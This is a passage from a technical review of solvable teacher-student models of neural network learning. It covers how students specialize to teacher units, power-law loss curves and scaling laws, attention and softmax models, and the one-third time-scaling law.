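In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) studied the activation He_2, for which the teacher units separate less cleanly. They measured how much of each teacher vector lies in the subspace spanned by the student's weights, because overlaps between individual quadratic units are uninformative. The teacher vectors are eigenvectors of Σ_p a_p t_p t_pᵀ with different eigenvalues, so they are well defined, unlike those of a quadratic teacher with equal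 strengths.

The student's overlaps form a matrix that obeys a closed differential equation. If one matrix starts larger than another, meaning that the larger minus the smaller has no negative eigenvalues, it stays larger throughout training. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore bounded the actual student's matrix between those of two students whose matrices start diagonal. For these two students, each direction evolves independently and has an exact solution, and the two solutions converge as d grows.

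The student finds direction p at a time proportional to p^β log d. For β above 1/2, the loss follows the same power of t as before, with the same floor K^(1−2β). The activation thus affects the time before the loss first drops, as it does for a target with one direction, but not the exponent of the power law.

For β below 1/2, the weak units together account for most of the variance, so the student must be nearly as wide as the teacher. The loss follows 1 − Ct^((1−2β)/β) instead of a power law. For β = 1/4, the loss hardly changes at first and then falls faster and faster. At β = 0, the student learns all directions at the same time, and the loss drops abruptly.

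The gradient-flow result applies to training all weights together. The proof for online SGD applies to a two-stage procedure. The first stage finds the subspace while keeping the student's vectors perpendicular and of length one, and the second fits their lengths and mixture on new examples. For β above 1/2, this takes about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that ordinary SGD gives the same scaling, and a simulation with 3,200 inputs, 2,400 teacher units and β = 1 produced a power law.

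### Inputs with a power-law spectrum

A smooth loss curve can also arise when all teacher units are equally strong but the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, Roman Worschech and Bernd Rosenow studied erf committee machines on Gaussian inputs with L distinct variances, the l-th proportional to l^(−(1+γ)). Each variance applies to an equal number of directions, and the average variance is one. The equations for the overlaps are no longer closed, so they also tracked overlaps weighted by powers of the input covariance, which multiplies the number of equations by L.

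The plateau shortens as L grows. For wide networks and large L, the time constant for escaping it is proportional to M²/(ηL), where one factor of M comes from how the learning rate η is scaled. When the average variance is fixed, adding more distinct variances raises the largest ones further above the average (the largest is about 0.6L times the average for γ = 1), and the student specializes faster along those directions. With two hidden units and 1,024 inputs, the plateau shrank and eventually vanished as L rose from 1 to 64.

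After specialization, the error falls as t^(−γ/(1+γ)) rather than exponentially, until the student has learned even the slowest directions. We can see why in a linear student, whose error along a direction of variance λ decays as λe^(−2ηλt). By time t, it has learned the directions with λ above about 1/(2ηt), and the errors along the remaining directions add up to the power law. This sum resembles the one over teacher units, but each term shrinks gradually instead of dropping abruptly. The student improves on every teacher unit along the high-variance directions first, so the smoothness of the curve does not come from many abrupt discoveries. When Worschech and Rosenow trained a linear student on CIFAR-5m images labeled by a linear teacher, the loss curves agreed with predictions from the images' measured variances.

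### Measured scaling laws

These models show that abrupt learning and smooth loss curves are compatible. They explain measured scaling laws only if real networks learn features of power-law strength at staggered times. A single measured exponent is weak evidence for this, because β can be chosen to fit it. A stronger test would check several exponents together, since one value of β fixes them all. If the loss floor falls as K^(−0.6), then β = 0.8, and the loss must fall as t^(−0.75) in training time and as n^(−0.375) in the number of examples.

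Michaud and colleagues looked for the power law directly by using a language model's gradients to group predictions that seem to rely on the same skill. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law that matched the model's measured scaling exponent, though they describe this result as tentative. Nguyen and Barbier note that word frequencies and the variances of natural images also follow power laws, but that neither directly measures the importance of features.

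*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), which tracked BERT language models during training, gives better evidence that learning can be staggered even when the loss curve is smooth. In a variant that suppressed one kind of attention to syntax, performance on phrases improved in clear jumps, at different times for different context lengths, while the validation loss declined gradually. In the standard model, the jumps seemed to coincide, though this may be because the saved checkpoints were too far apart to separate them.

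Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, followed the loss on each example and divided its changes among directions in weight space. For a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed the positions of the digits, and grouping them by the divided curves also revealed the skill of carrying. But Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough by the moment of greatest acceleration, which every curve has, so the date alone does not show that the change was abrupt.

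The predicted timing is less certain. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that a learning time inversely proportional to a skill's frequency makes sense only for SGD, where the gradient is proportional to the frequency. Different learning times change the exponent of the loss curve. If skill p accounts for a share of the loss proportional to 1/p², the loss falls as t^(−1/2) when the student learns that skill at a time proportional to p², but as 1/t when the time is proportional to p. Skills can also depend on one another, whereas the teacher's output is a sum of independent units. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports, based on training checkpoints, that language models learn component tasks before the composite tasks built from them.

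A loss curve can also follow a power law when the student learns all features in parallel. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained students on 1,024 sparse input features whose frequencies and strengths fall as power laws. When the student had a dimension for each feature, it learned them in order of frequency, and the exponent of the loss depended on both power laws. They then used a fixed random projection to compress the features into fewer dimensions, which made them overlap. This overlap is called superposition, and language models are thought to store features this way. With superposition, the student learned all the features in parallel, and its loss fell as about 1/t regardless of their frequencies and strengths, until its limited size stopped further progress.

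Chen and colleagues do not derive this exponent, which appeared only with a ReLU and a trainable bias at the output. Their student has a fixed projection, so it cannot learn features in the sense of turning its incoming weights. But sequential learning with β = 1 also predicts a loss that falls as 1/t, so we cannot distinguish the two from the shape of the curve alone.

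## Teachers with as many hidden units as inputs

The proof that a student finds many teacher units one at a time requires the teacher to have far fewer units than inputs, and the units to differ in strength. In October 2026, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt worked out the case where the teacher has about as many units as inputs and all the units are equally strong. In this case, the student learns about the units collectively for most of training and matches individual ones only late.

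Their teacher and student both have k hidden units, and k grows in proportion to the input dimension d. All output weights are equal, and the output is divided by √k. The teacher's weights are independent Gaussians, so its units point in random directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. The student also starts with independent Gaussian weights and trains by online SGD on noiseless labels. After each step, the whole weight matrix is rescaled to a fixed total length.

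### More overlaps than weights

With three student and three teacher units, 15 equations describe training, whatever the input dimension. With k = d = 560, the largest size that Zhou and colleagues simulated, the overlap matrix R has 313,600 entries and Q has 157,080 distinct ones. The student has only 313,600 weights, so tracking the overlaps is no simpler than tracking the weights. The theorem that justifies the equations also assumes that the number of units stays fixed as d grows.

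Zhou and colleagues therefore follow the distribution of the overlaps instead of each one. For every power p, let

R_p = (1/k) Σ_in (R_in)^p

and define Q_p and T_p in the same way. By the Hermite identity, the part of the mean squared error that comes from degree p is (c_p²/p!)(T_p − 2R_p + Q_p), so these averages determine the error. Their equations of motion do not close, however, because they contain products such as Σ T_ij R_im R_jm that the averages do not determine.

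To close the equations, Zhou and colleagues treat the overlaps as jointly Gaussian. This is accurate for random weights, and they assume it stays accurate until specialization. A Gaussian is fixed by its means and covariances, so every product can be written in terms of the averages for p = 1 and p = 2. In simulations with 400 units and 100 inputs, the resulting equations tracked the loss closely, all the way to zero for the activation He_1 + ½He_2, and until the student reached a plateau for ReLU, tanh and ELU (a relative of ReLU that curves down towards −1 for negative inputs).

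### Learning without matching

The student learns the teacher's linear part first. After each example, R_1 changes on average by

(2ηc_1²/d)(T_1 − R_1)

so the gap between R_1 and T_1 shrinks by a factor of e every d/(2ηc_1²) examples. This result does not need the Gaussian assumption. Individual overlaps hardly notice it. T_1 is about 1, and R_1 reaches it when the average overlap is 1/k. For k = d = 560, that is 0.0018, while chance overlaps are typically 0.042.

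The quadratic part takes longer to learn, about d²/η examples. It depends on the teacher through a symmetric matrix, the sum of t_i t_iᵀ over all units, which has about d²/2 different entries. This stage doesn't occur for activations without a quadratic component, such as tanh and erf.

Once the student has fitted both parts, its weights satisfy two conditions:

Σ_i w_i = Σ_i t_i and Σ_i w_i w_iᵀ = Σ_i t_i t_iᵀ

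The second condition makes the student's weight matrix equal to the teacher's up to a rotation that mixes the units, as in the example with three ReLU units. For k = d = 560, the rotations that also preserve the sum form a family with about 156,000 dimensions, so almost half of the student's degrees of freedom remain. The typical overlap has only risen from 0.042 to 0.060, and the overlaps still follow a Gaussian distribution, with no unit standing out. On the plateau of a narrow erf network, by contrast, all student units are alike.

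The student's error on this plateau is twice that of the best quadratic approximation to the teacher. The higher-degree part of the student's output is unrelated to the teacher's, so it adds as much error as failing to learn the teacher's higher-degree part does. For ReLU with k = d, the student leaves about 5% of the label variance unexplained, compared with about 2.7% for the best quadratic approximation.

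The table gives the timetable, omitting logarithms from the second column. The last column is calculated from Zhou and colleagues' equations for a ReLU student with k = d = 560 and η = 0.1. The figure for specialization assumes a growth constant of one, a value their analysis does not determine.

| Stage | Examples needed | ReLU example |
|---|---|---|
| Linear part | d/η | about 11,000 |
| Quadratic part | d²/η | about 5 million |
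| Specialization, fixed learning rate | k^(1+r/2)/η | roughly 600 million |

### The specialization exponent

The number r in the last row is the specialization exponent, the lowest degree above two at which the activation has a nonzero Hermite coefficient. It is 4 for ReLU, whose cubic coefficient is zero, and 3 for tanh and ELU. Once the student has fitted the linear and quadratic parts, they contribute nothing to the average gradient, so the degree-r part has to separate the units.

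Let m be the overlap of a student unit with the teacher unit it happens to be closest to. Let b_r = c_r²/r! be the variance that degree r contributes to a unit's output, and let a be the average squared slope of the activation. On the plateau, the average change in m per example is approximately

(2ηb_r/kd) [r m^(r−1) − 2ηa m]

The first term pulls the student toward the teacher and has the same power of m as for a target with one hidden direction. The second is the overlap lost when the weights are rescaled after each noisy step.

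At the start of the plateau, m is the largest of the unit's k chance overlaps, which is of order √(log k / k). If the learning rate is small enough to ignore the noise, the time to reach a sizeable overlap is of order

k^(1+r/2) / (η (log k)^((r−2)/2))

Doubling both the width and the input dimension therefore multiplies the time by about 8 for ReLU and 5.7 for tanh, ignoring logarithmic factors.

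If noise limits the learning rate, then η can be at most about r m^(r−2)/(2a) at the start of the plateau. This limit shrinks as the network grows, and the number of examples becomes

k^r / (log k)^(r−2)

or roughly k⁴ for ReLU and k³ for tanh. A single student unit learning from a single teacher unit with information exponent r needs only about d^(r−1) examples. The extra factor of k arises because each teacher unit supplies only a small part of the label, and the student must pick it out from all the others that it has not yet resolved.

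This derivation makes a strong simplification by reducing a wide network to one overlap. The other units also affect the growth of m, and for even r their contributions can be as large as the teacher's pull. Zhou and colleagues assume that these contributions do not cancel the pull on average. They checked this in simulations, where the measured growth stayed within constant bounds of the predicted rate.

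To test when networks specialize, they trained networks with k = d at a fixed learning rate of 0.1. The activations were He_1 + ½He_2 plus a term of degree r = 3, 4, 5 or 6. They counted a network as specialized once its best one-to-one matching score, which used squared overlaps for even r, had risen 0.1 above its plateau value. Up to k = d = 560, the specialization times followed the noise-free formula for all four values of r, and the learning rate did not have to shrink as the network grew.

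### Why the noise does less harm than expected

By the noise-limited formula, a learning rate of 0.1 is too large for the bigger networks. For r = 4 and k = 560, the limit is roughly 0.04. The experiment exceeded this limit by a factor of only two or three, so it is a modest test, but the student still specialized on the noise-free schedule. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call quadratic shielding.

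On the plateau, the student's error on each example contains only components of degree r and above. The gradient multiplies this error by the slope of each unit's activation, which still contains the linear and quadratic components. These components do not change the overlaps on average, but they add noise to the gradient. The variance of this noise is proportional to b_r, whereas for a pure degree-r activation it would be proportional to b_r².

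The extra fluctuations push the weights in directions that worsen the student's fit to the linear and quadratic parts. Training corrects these errors on a time scale of d²/η, long before specialization, so most of these pushes do not accumulate. If the weights always satisfied the two conditions above exactly, the linear and quadratic contributions to the gradient would cancel on every example. The variance would then be proportional to b_r², and the largest usable learning rate would rise by a factor of about a/b_r.

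For ReLU, a is 1/2 and b_4 is 0.0066, so at the noise-limited learning rate the student specializes about 75 times sooner, although the number of examples it needs still grows as k⁴. At a fixed learning rate, shielding instead extends the range of network sizes over which the noise-free formula holds.

The cancellation is exact only for weights that satisfy the conditions, and ordinary SGD does not enforce them at every step. Zhou and colleagues assume that the fast correction keeps the weights close enough to satisfying them. To check this, they made 16 copies of a student on the plateau, with k = d = 100, and trained each on a different stream of examples from the same teacher. Over short periods, the variance of the copies' overlaps grew at a rate proportional to b_r. Over periods longer than the time needed to correct the quadratic part, the rate was proportional to b_r². This supports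 the assumption more directly than the timing experiment does, but they tested only activations with r = 3 and r = 4 at one network size.

### Wrong signs and cancelling pairs

Specialization is visible in a histogram of all the teacher-student overlaps. Before specialization, the overlaps form a single Gaussian distribution. Then some of them move beyond the largest value expected by chance, until there is about one large overlap per student unit, while the rest stay Gaussian. Early on, several student units may move towards the same teacher unit, so a one-to-one matching can take longer to emerge.

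Which way the units turn depends on the activation. Zhou and colleagues describe three patterns:

| Activation | Nonlinear components | What the student units do |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, GELU, softplus | even degrees only | align with a teacher unit or point the opposite way |
| tanh, erf | odd degrees only | align, while some pairs temporarily cancel each other |
| ELU | even and odd degrees | align |

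For ReLU, the degree-four term pulls a unit equally strongly towards t and −t, so the sign of the unit's largest overlap at the start decides which way it turns. A unit that ends at −t has the right nonlinear part but the wrong linear part, because ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z. With fixed output weights, the student can fit the teacher perfectly only if all its units have the correct sign, so a student with a unit at −t gets stuck with some error left. The bad minimum that Safran and Shamir found for six ReLU units also had one unit pointing roughly the wrong way.

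The tanh function is odd, so the outputs of two units with opposite weight vectors cancel exactly. Some student units form such pairs during the transition, which can lower the error because the output of a unit that matches no teacher unit is unrelated to the teacher's. The pairs eventually break up, and every student unit aligns with its own teacher unit. ELU units turn in the right direction without pairing, because their cubic component fixes the sign and their even component prevents cancellation.

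In the final stage, refinement, the matched overlaps grow towards one. If they all have the same value m, the component of degree p makes them grow at a rate proportional to m^(p−1)(1 − m²), as it does for a target with one hidden direction. For ReLU-like activations, overlaps can also end at −1, and refinement does not correct a wrong sign.

A few numbers are again enough to describe training if each student unit is matched to a teacher unit from the start. Zhou and colleagues initialized an ELU student at the teacher's weights plus random noise half as large. They modeled the distribution of overlaps as a Gaussian plus one spike for the matched pairs, and five averages reproduced the whole run. No comparably simple description exists for the transition in between, when the units of a randomly initialized student first align with particular teacher units.

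### The best any learner could do

Specialization may be slow because of a weakness in online SGD or because the data contain too little information. To tell which, one can calculate the lowest error that any method could reach from a given number of examples. The Bayes-optimal student achieves this error by averaging the outputs of all possible students, weighting each by its probability given the data, the architecture, and the distribution from which the teacher's weights were drawn.

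*Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) derived a closed formula for the Bayes-optimal error when the activation is quadratic and the number of examples is proportional to d², where d is the input dimension, and so comparable to the number of weights. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extended the calculation to general activations.

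They found two phases. Below a critical value of n/d², the optimal student learns the linear part of the teacher and as much of the quadratic part as the data allow, but no individual units. They call this phase universal because the error is the same whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or, for example, each either +1 or −1. Above the critical value, student units align with teacher units. If all output weights are equal, almost all units align together. If the output weights differ, the strongest units align first.

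These phases resemble the plateau and specialization in online training, and Zhou and colleagues attribute both the plateau and the universal phase to the freedom to rotate the units. The optimal student does better than a single trained one because it averages over many rotated students, whose unrelated higher-degree outputs cancel. With the quadratic part fully learned, it would have half the plateau error.

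The calculation uses the non-rigorous replica method from statistical physics and assumes that the outputs of the teacher and of sampled students follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Barbier and colleagues tested this assumption for ReLU with 300 inputs, 150 units and 270,000 examples. A statistic summarising the joint distribution agreed with the prediction to within 1.5% on average.

Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the theory is exact for networks with one hidden layer and no quadratic component. With a quadratic component, it may be only approximate. For a purely quadratic activation and Gaussian weights, the numerical solution appears to give specialization when the teacher has fewer units than inputs, although a rigorous result rules this out. The quantity that the theory maximises differs by at most about 1% between the solutions with and without specialization, and they could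 not exclude numerical error.

Practical algorithms can fail to specialize even with enough data for the optimal student to do so. In Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, a sampling algorithm got stuck before specializing when the teacher's weights were all +1 or −1. For Gaussian weights, Adam and a more sophisticated sampler could find the specialized solution, but the time needed grew exponentially with d. The difficulty depends on the output weights. It is clearest when they take only a few values, and the evidence is inconclusive for some other choices. The Adam students that came close to the optimum in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* learned from teachers whose units had power-law strengths.

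Zhou and colleagues' teacher, whose output weights are all equal, is of the difficult kind. Online SGD still reaches specialization in a number of steps polynomial in k, because it uses far more data. For k = d = 560, d² is about 314,000, while k³ is 176 million and k⁴ is 98 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The extra examples seem to make an exponentially long search unnecessary.

### The noise sensitivity exponent

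Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, ask how many examples an efficient algorithm needs when the teacher is wide but still much narrower than its input. In their limit, d goes to infinity first and the number of teacher units M afterwards. The answer depends on the noise sensitivity exponent β, the smallest whole number for which

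E[g(z)^β (z² − 1)] ≠ 0

An activation has β = 1 if it has a quadratic component, as ReLU and ELU do. Most others have β = 2, including tanh, because tanh² grows with |z| and so correlates positively with z² − 1. β is larger than 2 only if the activation and its square both have zero correlation with z² − 1, and no even polynomial of degree below 20 meets this condition.

When an algorithm is used to recover one teacher unit, the outputs of the other M − 1 units act like Gaussian noise, and the target unit contributes only g(z)/√M to the label. Raising the label to the power β produces a term g(z)^β/M^(β/2), which is correlated with z² − 1. The signal is therefore of order M^(−β/2), while the sampling noise is of order √(d/n), so the signal exceeds the noise once n is larger than about M^β d.

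Defilippis and colleagues proved this rate for even activations and approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that is the best of a broad class of first-order methods. For other activations, their calculation is not rigorous. With β = 1, message passing specializes at about Md examples. With β above 1, it fails with any number of examples much smaller than M^(3/2)d, and they leave open whether it needs M^β d. An optimal student needs only about Md examples for every β, so for tanh there is a gap between the number of examples an optimal student needs and the number efficient algorithms need, and this gap grows with the number of units.

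Their definition of specialization is looser than the one Zhou and colleagues use. It counts any student that has learned more than the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, even if its units are still mixtures of several teacher units. For ReLU, learning the quadratic part is enough to meet this definition. The results do not cover M = d, but substituting it turns Md into d², the number of examples at which online SGD learns the quadratic part. The conjectured rate for tanh becomes d³, the same power as the noise-limited time of online SGD.

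Message passing reuses a stored dataset many times, whereas the training times from Zhou and colleagues assume a fresh example at every step. Reusing examples lets a student learn from powers of the labels, so it might also shorten the plateau of a wide network, but nobody has worked out by how much.

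## Teachers with several layers, attention or softmax outputs

Committee machines and index models have one hidden layer, so their features are directions in input space. Units in a second hidden layer take the first layer's outputs as input, so their features are nonlinear functions of the original input. Attention layers and softmax outputs, which language models use, add functions that act on several numbers at once. Solvable teachers exist with several layers, with attention and with softmax outputs, though each relies on strong simplifications.

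### Features built from other features

The simplest hierarchical teacher that Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) study in *The Computational Advantage of Depth* computes its labels in three steps:

z_i = t_i·x, with i running from 1 to M

h = (1/√M) Σ_i a_i P(z_i)

y = g(h)

The teacher's first-layer features are M = d^ε perpendicular directions t_i, with ε between 0 and 1. The second-layer feature h is a sum of polynomials P of the first-layer responses, with fixed weights a_i. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1/2, the teacher has 100 first-layer features and one second-layer feature.

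In the main example, ε = 1/2, P = He_2 + He_3 and g = tanh. Since h is a sum of many independent terms, it is nearly Gaussian, and we can expand tanh in Hermite polynomials of h. The first component is h, which has terms of degree two and three in the input. The next is He_3(h), whose lowest-degree terms have degree six because they are products of three quadratic terms.

A kernel method has to fit these components as polynomials in all d inputs. A two-layer student does better because its first layer can find the space spanned by the t_i from about Md = d^1.5 examples, roughly the number of entries in those vectors. Its output weights then fit polynomials in only √d variables, so fitting a component of degree k takes about d^(k/2) examples.

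A three-layer student finds the same space. Its second layer then uses about d^1.5 more examples to fit h, a cubic polynomial in √d variables. The last layer only fits a function of one number, which takes very few examples. The table gives the numbers of examples for d = 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

| Student | To fit the part linear in h | To fit the next part, He_3(h) |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | d³ = 10¹² | d⁶ = 10²⁴ |
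| Two layers | d^1.5 = 1 million | d³ = 10¹² |
| Three layers | d^1.5 = 1 million | d^1.5 = 1 million |

If h has variance one, the linear part of tanh(h) accounts for 93% of its variance, but the linear part of the steeper tanh(3h) accounts for only 78%. The advantage of depth is therefore largest when the outer function is strongly nonlinear.

Depth helps because each layer reduces the dimension of the next layer's problem, in this example from 10,000 to 100 to 1. The same argument applies to deeper teachers. Suppose the second layer has d^(1/4) features, each a cubic function of its own block of first-layer features, and the label depends on one cubic function of the second-layer features. The student needs about d^1.5 examples to learn the first layer, d^1.75 for the second and d^0.75 for the third, so the second layer determines the total.

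Dandi and colleagues proved the three-layer result for a teacher with one second-layer feature. Their proof trains the layers in turn and rescales the first layer's units to length one after every step. It then takes one large step on the second layer, corrected for correlations among the first layer's units. In the example, the second layer would need d³ training samples without that correction, instead of d^1.5.

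The theorem also requires Gaussian inputs, equal weights a_i, a quadratic component in P and a linear component in g, and g must have no components from degree two through the degree of P. This last, technical condition excludes tanh when P is cubic, so the example is supported only by the scaling argument and simulations. For deeper teachers, the paper proves only that one step finds the last feature if the student already has the previous layer's features exactly.

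### Overlap between functions

Comparing the second-layer weights of student and teacher would be uninformative, because the student's second layer takes the student's own first-layer units as input, and in the proof these are random mixtures of the teacher's. A second-layer feature fits Bruna and Hsu's general definition, in which the label is g(Φ(x)) and the feature map Φ can be any function of the input. A direction is the special case where Φ is linear.

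Alignment with such a feature is a correlation between two functions. Dandi and colleagues average the product of the student unit's weighted sum ĥ(x) and the teacher's h(x) over random inputs, and divide by the typical size of ĥ:

E[ĥ(x) h(x)] / √E[ĥ(x)²]

For linear features and Gaussian inputs, this agrees with the usual overlap.

In simulations with tanh(3h), the overlaps in both layers rose sharply at about d^1.5 examples, whether the layers were trained one after another or together by ordinary gradient descent. The three-layer student also reached a lower error than any two-layer student could with the same number of examples. The simulated input dimension was fairly low, and the overlaps were sizeable but did not reach one.

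### Attention by content or by position

An attention layer replaces each vector in a sequence of token vectors with a weighted average of all of them. It computes the weights with a softmax, which exponentiates each score in a list and divides the results by their sum. Cui, Behrens and colleagues study a teacher of this kind in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (2024). The teacher's input is two tokens, x_1 and x_2, which are independent Gaussian vectors.

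The teacher has one weight vector t and computes s_i = t·x_i/√d for each token. Token i gives token j a weight proportional to exp(s_i s_j). The teacher's attention matrix is

(1 − ω) softmax(s_i s_j) + ωA

where A is a fixed matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The first term depends on the tokens' content and the second only on their positions, and ω sets the balance between them.

The student applies the same softmax with its own weight vector w and no fixed matrix, after adding a known vector p to the first token and subtracting it from the second. Its sums are therefore w·x_1/√d + c and w·x_2/√d − c, where c is proportional to the overlap of w with p. If c dominates, the scores are c² within a token and −c² between tokens, whatever the tokens contain. Setting c = 0.45 then gives attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the same as A.

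Cui and colleagues found two kinds of minimum in the training loss. In the semantic solution, w overlaps with t but not with p, and in the positional solution the reverse is true. The student has to learn only one number, the size of c, to reach the positional solution, but all d entries of t to reach the semantic one.

With n training examples, the positional solution has a lower training loss than the semantic one when n/d is below a threshold, and a higher loss above it. The threshold rises with ω, because a more positional teacher makes its content-dependent part harder to detect. At ω = 0.3, the test error dropped noticeably at this threshold.

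They also trained a layer that learns its 2 × 2 attention matrix directly, so its attention weights cannot depend on the tokens' content. At ω = 0.3, this simpler layer outperformed the attention student below the number of examples at which the semantic solution becomes the better fit. The attention student overtook it only at or above that number.

The model is solvable because n and d grow in proportion while the number of tokens stays fixed, and because one vector determines all the attention scores. Queries and keys, which attention layers normally compute with separate matrices, share this vector. The layer has one head and averages the tokens themselves instead of a learned transformation of them. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but its predictions agreed well with gradient descent at d = 1,000.

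### Which solution training finds

These results describe the minima of the loss, not how training reaches them. Cui and colleagues reached the two solutions by starting gradient descent at t or at p. From random weights, gradient descent could end in either solution or get stuck elsewhere.

*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) analyses training from a random start, using nearly the same teacher and online SGD with weights of fixed length. The error then depends only on the overlaps with t and p, which both start at about 1/√d. Leaving this starting region takes about d log d examples, as it does for a single-index target with information exponent 2.

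After that, the student quickly aligns fully with either t or p, but not always with the one that gives the lower error. For the strongest positional term tested, theory predicts that training leads to the semantic solution below ω ≈ 0.64 and to the positional solution above it. At ω = 0.67 the semantic solution still has the lower error, but the steepest direction at the start leads to the positional one. Over 64 runs at each value of ω with d = 1,000, the share that ended in the semantic solution changed gradually near the predicted point. A single-index student with the teacher's link function does not have two such competing solutions.

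Position vectors can also make the start of training easier. For a target with a degree-four component in each token, adding them lowers the exponent from 4 to 2, but the student may then reach a positional minimum. When the label was a sum of He_2 terms, one for each of L tokens, a student that shared one weight vector across tokens learned about L² times faster than one with separate weights for each token.

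### Attention matrices of high rank

An attention matrix built from one weight vector has rank one, but in practical networks the rank can grow with the dimension. In *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*, Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025) calculate the lowest possible error for full-width attention. They find sharp transitions as the amount of data grows, and that gradient descent can reach the optimum.

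*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova and colleagues, 2026) analyzes online training. The scores are now x_iᵀSx_j/√d, where S is a d × d matrix. In high dimensions these scores become jointly Gaussian, so the error again depends on a few numbers, but the equations for training do not close. If S = WWᵀ, averages of products of two such matrices depend on averages of products of three, and so on without end. Truncating this chain leaves an error that shrinks exponentially with the length kept.

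The raw overlap Tr(S_1S_2)/d is misleading here because it is large even for unrelated matrices of the form WWᵀ, whose eigenvalues are all zero or positive. Subtracting each matrix's average eigenvalue from its diagonal gives a centred overlap, which is zero for unrelated matrices.

The common part still helps the student learn, because it makes both the student's and the teacher's scores depend on the input's length. For square W with independent Gaussian entries, the correlation between their scores starts at 0.5, and the information exponent no longer causes a long search. Xu and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the student reaches a sizeable centred overlap after about d² log d examples.

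A student that trains the entries of S directly lacks this initial correlation. In simulations with d = 400, it learned a teacher with a linear activation but made almost no progress when the activation was He_2 or He_3. The student with S = WWᵀ learned all three. If S = UVᵀ, with separate U and V as in practical attention, the average score changes first. The centred overlap then grows on the same d² log d scale only if this change has broken the initial symmetry. These proofs assume Gaussian tokens, fresh examples, a smooth loss and strong enough weight decay.

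### Softmax outputs and the one-third law

Language models and classifiers use a softmax to turn scores, called logits, into probabilities. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolate this last step in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*. The teacher and student each have n outputs and one weight matrix, W* for the teacher and W for the student. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities, which differs from the usual cross-entropy by a constant.

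The standard deviation of the teacher's logits, β*, measures how peaked its probabilities are. When β* is large, nearly all the probability goes to one output, and the student can match this only by growing its weights. In their runs, the weights of a student that started from zero aligned with the teacher's early, as in small linear networks, and then mostly grew in size. They therefore assume that the student's weights W are always proportional to the teacher's weights W*. This lets them describe training with one number, the standard deviation β of the student's logits.

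The consequences follow from inputs on which the two largest logits are nearly equal. Divide the logits by β and let Δ be the gap between the top two. If the teacher always picks the larger, the student's loss on that input is about ln(1 + e^(−βΔ)), which is negligible unless Δ is below about 1/β. Let ρ be the probability density of the gap at zero. The average loss is then

L ≈ ρ ∫ ln(1 + e^(−βΔ)) dΔ = (π²/12) ρ/β

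and gradient flow gives

dβ/dτ = −(1/n) dL/dβ ∝ 1/β²

so β grows as τ^(1/3) and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3). Halving the loss takes eight times as long. With two outputs and independent Gaussian logits, ρ is 0.56 and L is about 0.46/β. The student reaches β = 10 and a loss of 0.046 at about τ = 1,400, and needs until about τ = 11,500 to halve this loss.

The law holds only while β is well above √(2 ln n) (3.1 for 128 outputs) and well below β*. Closer to β*, the loss falls exponentially. Assuming Gaussian inputs, one layer and gradient flow simplifies the calculation, but only the aligned-student approximation reduces the whole matrix to a single number.

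Liu and colleagues tested this approximation in several ways:

- They computed the loss and its gradient numerically for aligned students at β* = 100. These fell as β to the powers −1.15 and −2.26, compared with −1 and −2 in theory.
- They trained students from zero with Adam. At the best learning rate, the loss followed the one-third law, and β grew with an exponent of 0.38.
- They started students with large weights unrelated to the teacher's. The loss first dropped sharply, and β sometimes shrank, but all the runs later converged to the predicted curve.
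- They added weight decay. The loss still fell as τ^(−1/3), but β barely grew, so the student must have improved by turning.

The approximation clearly fails in the last test, and they have only a heuristic explanation of why the exponent survives.

They also fitted a power law plus a constant to the test losses of the Pythia language models, which have public training checkpoints, and found exponents close to 1/3. This agrees with the theory, but a student that learns features of strength p^(−0.6) one at a time also has a loss that falls as t^(−1/3). The growth of the logits is a more specific test of the theory. In Pythia, the standard deviation of the logits first grew with an exponent near 1/3 but later stopped growing while the loss kept falling.

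### Noise and classification errors

A student whose weights are exactly proportional to the teacher's ranks the outputs in the same order and never makes a classification error, so the approximation cannot predict test accuracy. In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) derive the law without assuming alignment. They train the student by online SGD on the teacher's top-ranked class and track its overlap D with the teacher, after subtracting the average over classes, and the variance v of the part of the student perpendicular to the teacher.

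They proved that D grows without limit while v stays bounded, so the student's direction converges to the teacher's. At a fixed learning rate η, noise from individual examples stops v from falling to zero. With η = 1 and one example per step, their equations give v a lower limit of about 0.25. The angle between student and teacher is about √v/D radians, or three degrees at D = 10.

The error rate is proportional to this angle. Since D grows as the one-third power of time, the error rate falls as t^(−1/3), like the loss, but for a different reason. Without noise from individual examples, the loss would still follow this law but the error rate would not. If the learning rate decays as t^(−γ), with γ below 1, the error rate falls as t^(−(2+γ)/6) and the loss as t^(−(1−γ)/3). With γ = 0.5, the error rate falls as t^(−0.42) and the loss as t^(−0.17), so accuracy improves faster and the loss more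 slowly than with a constant learning rate.

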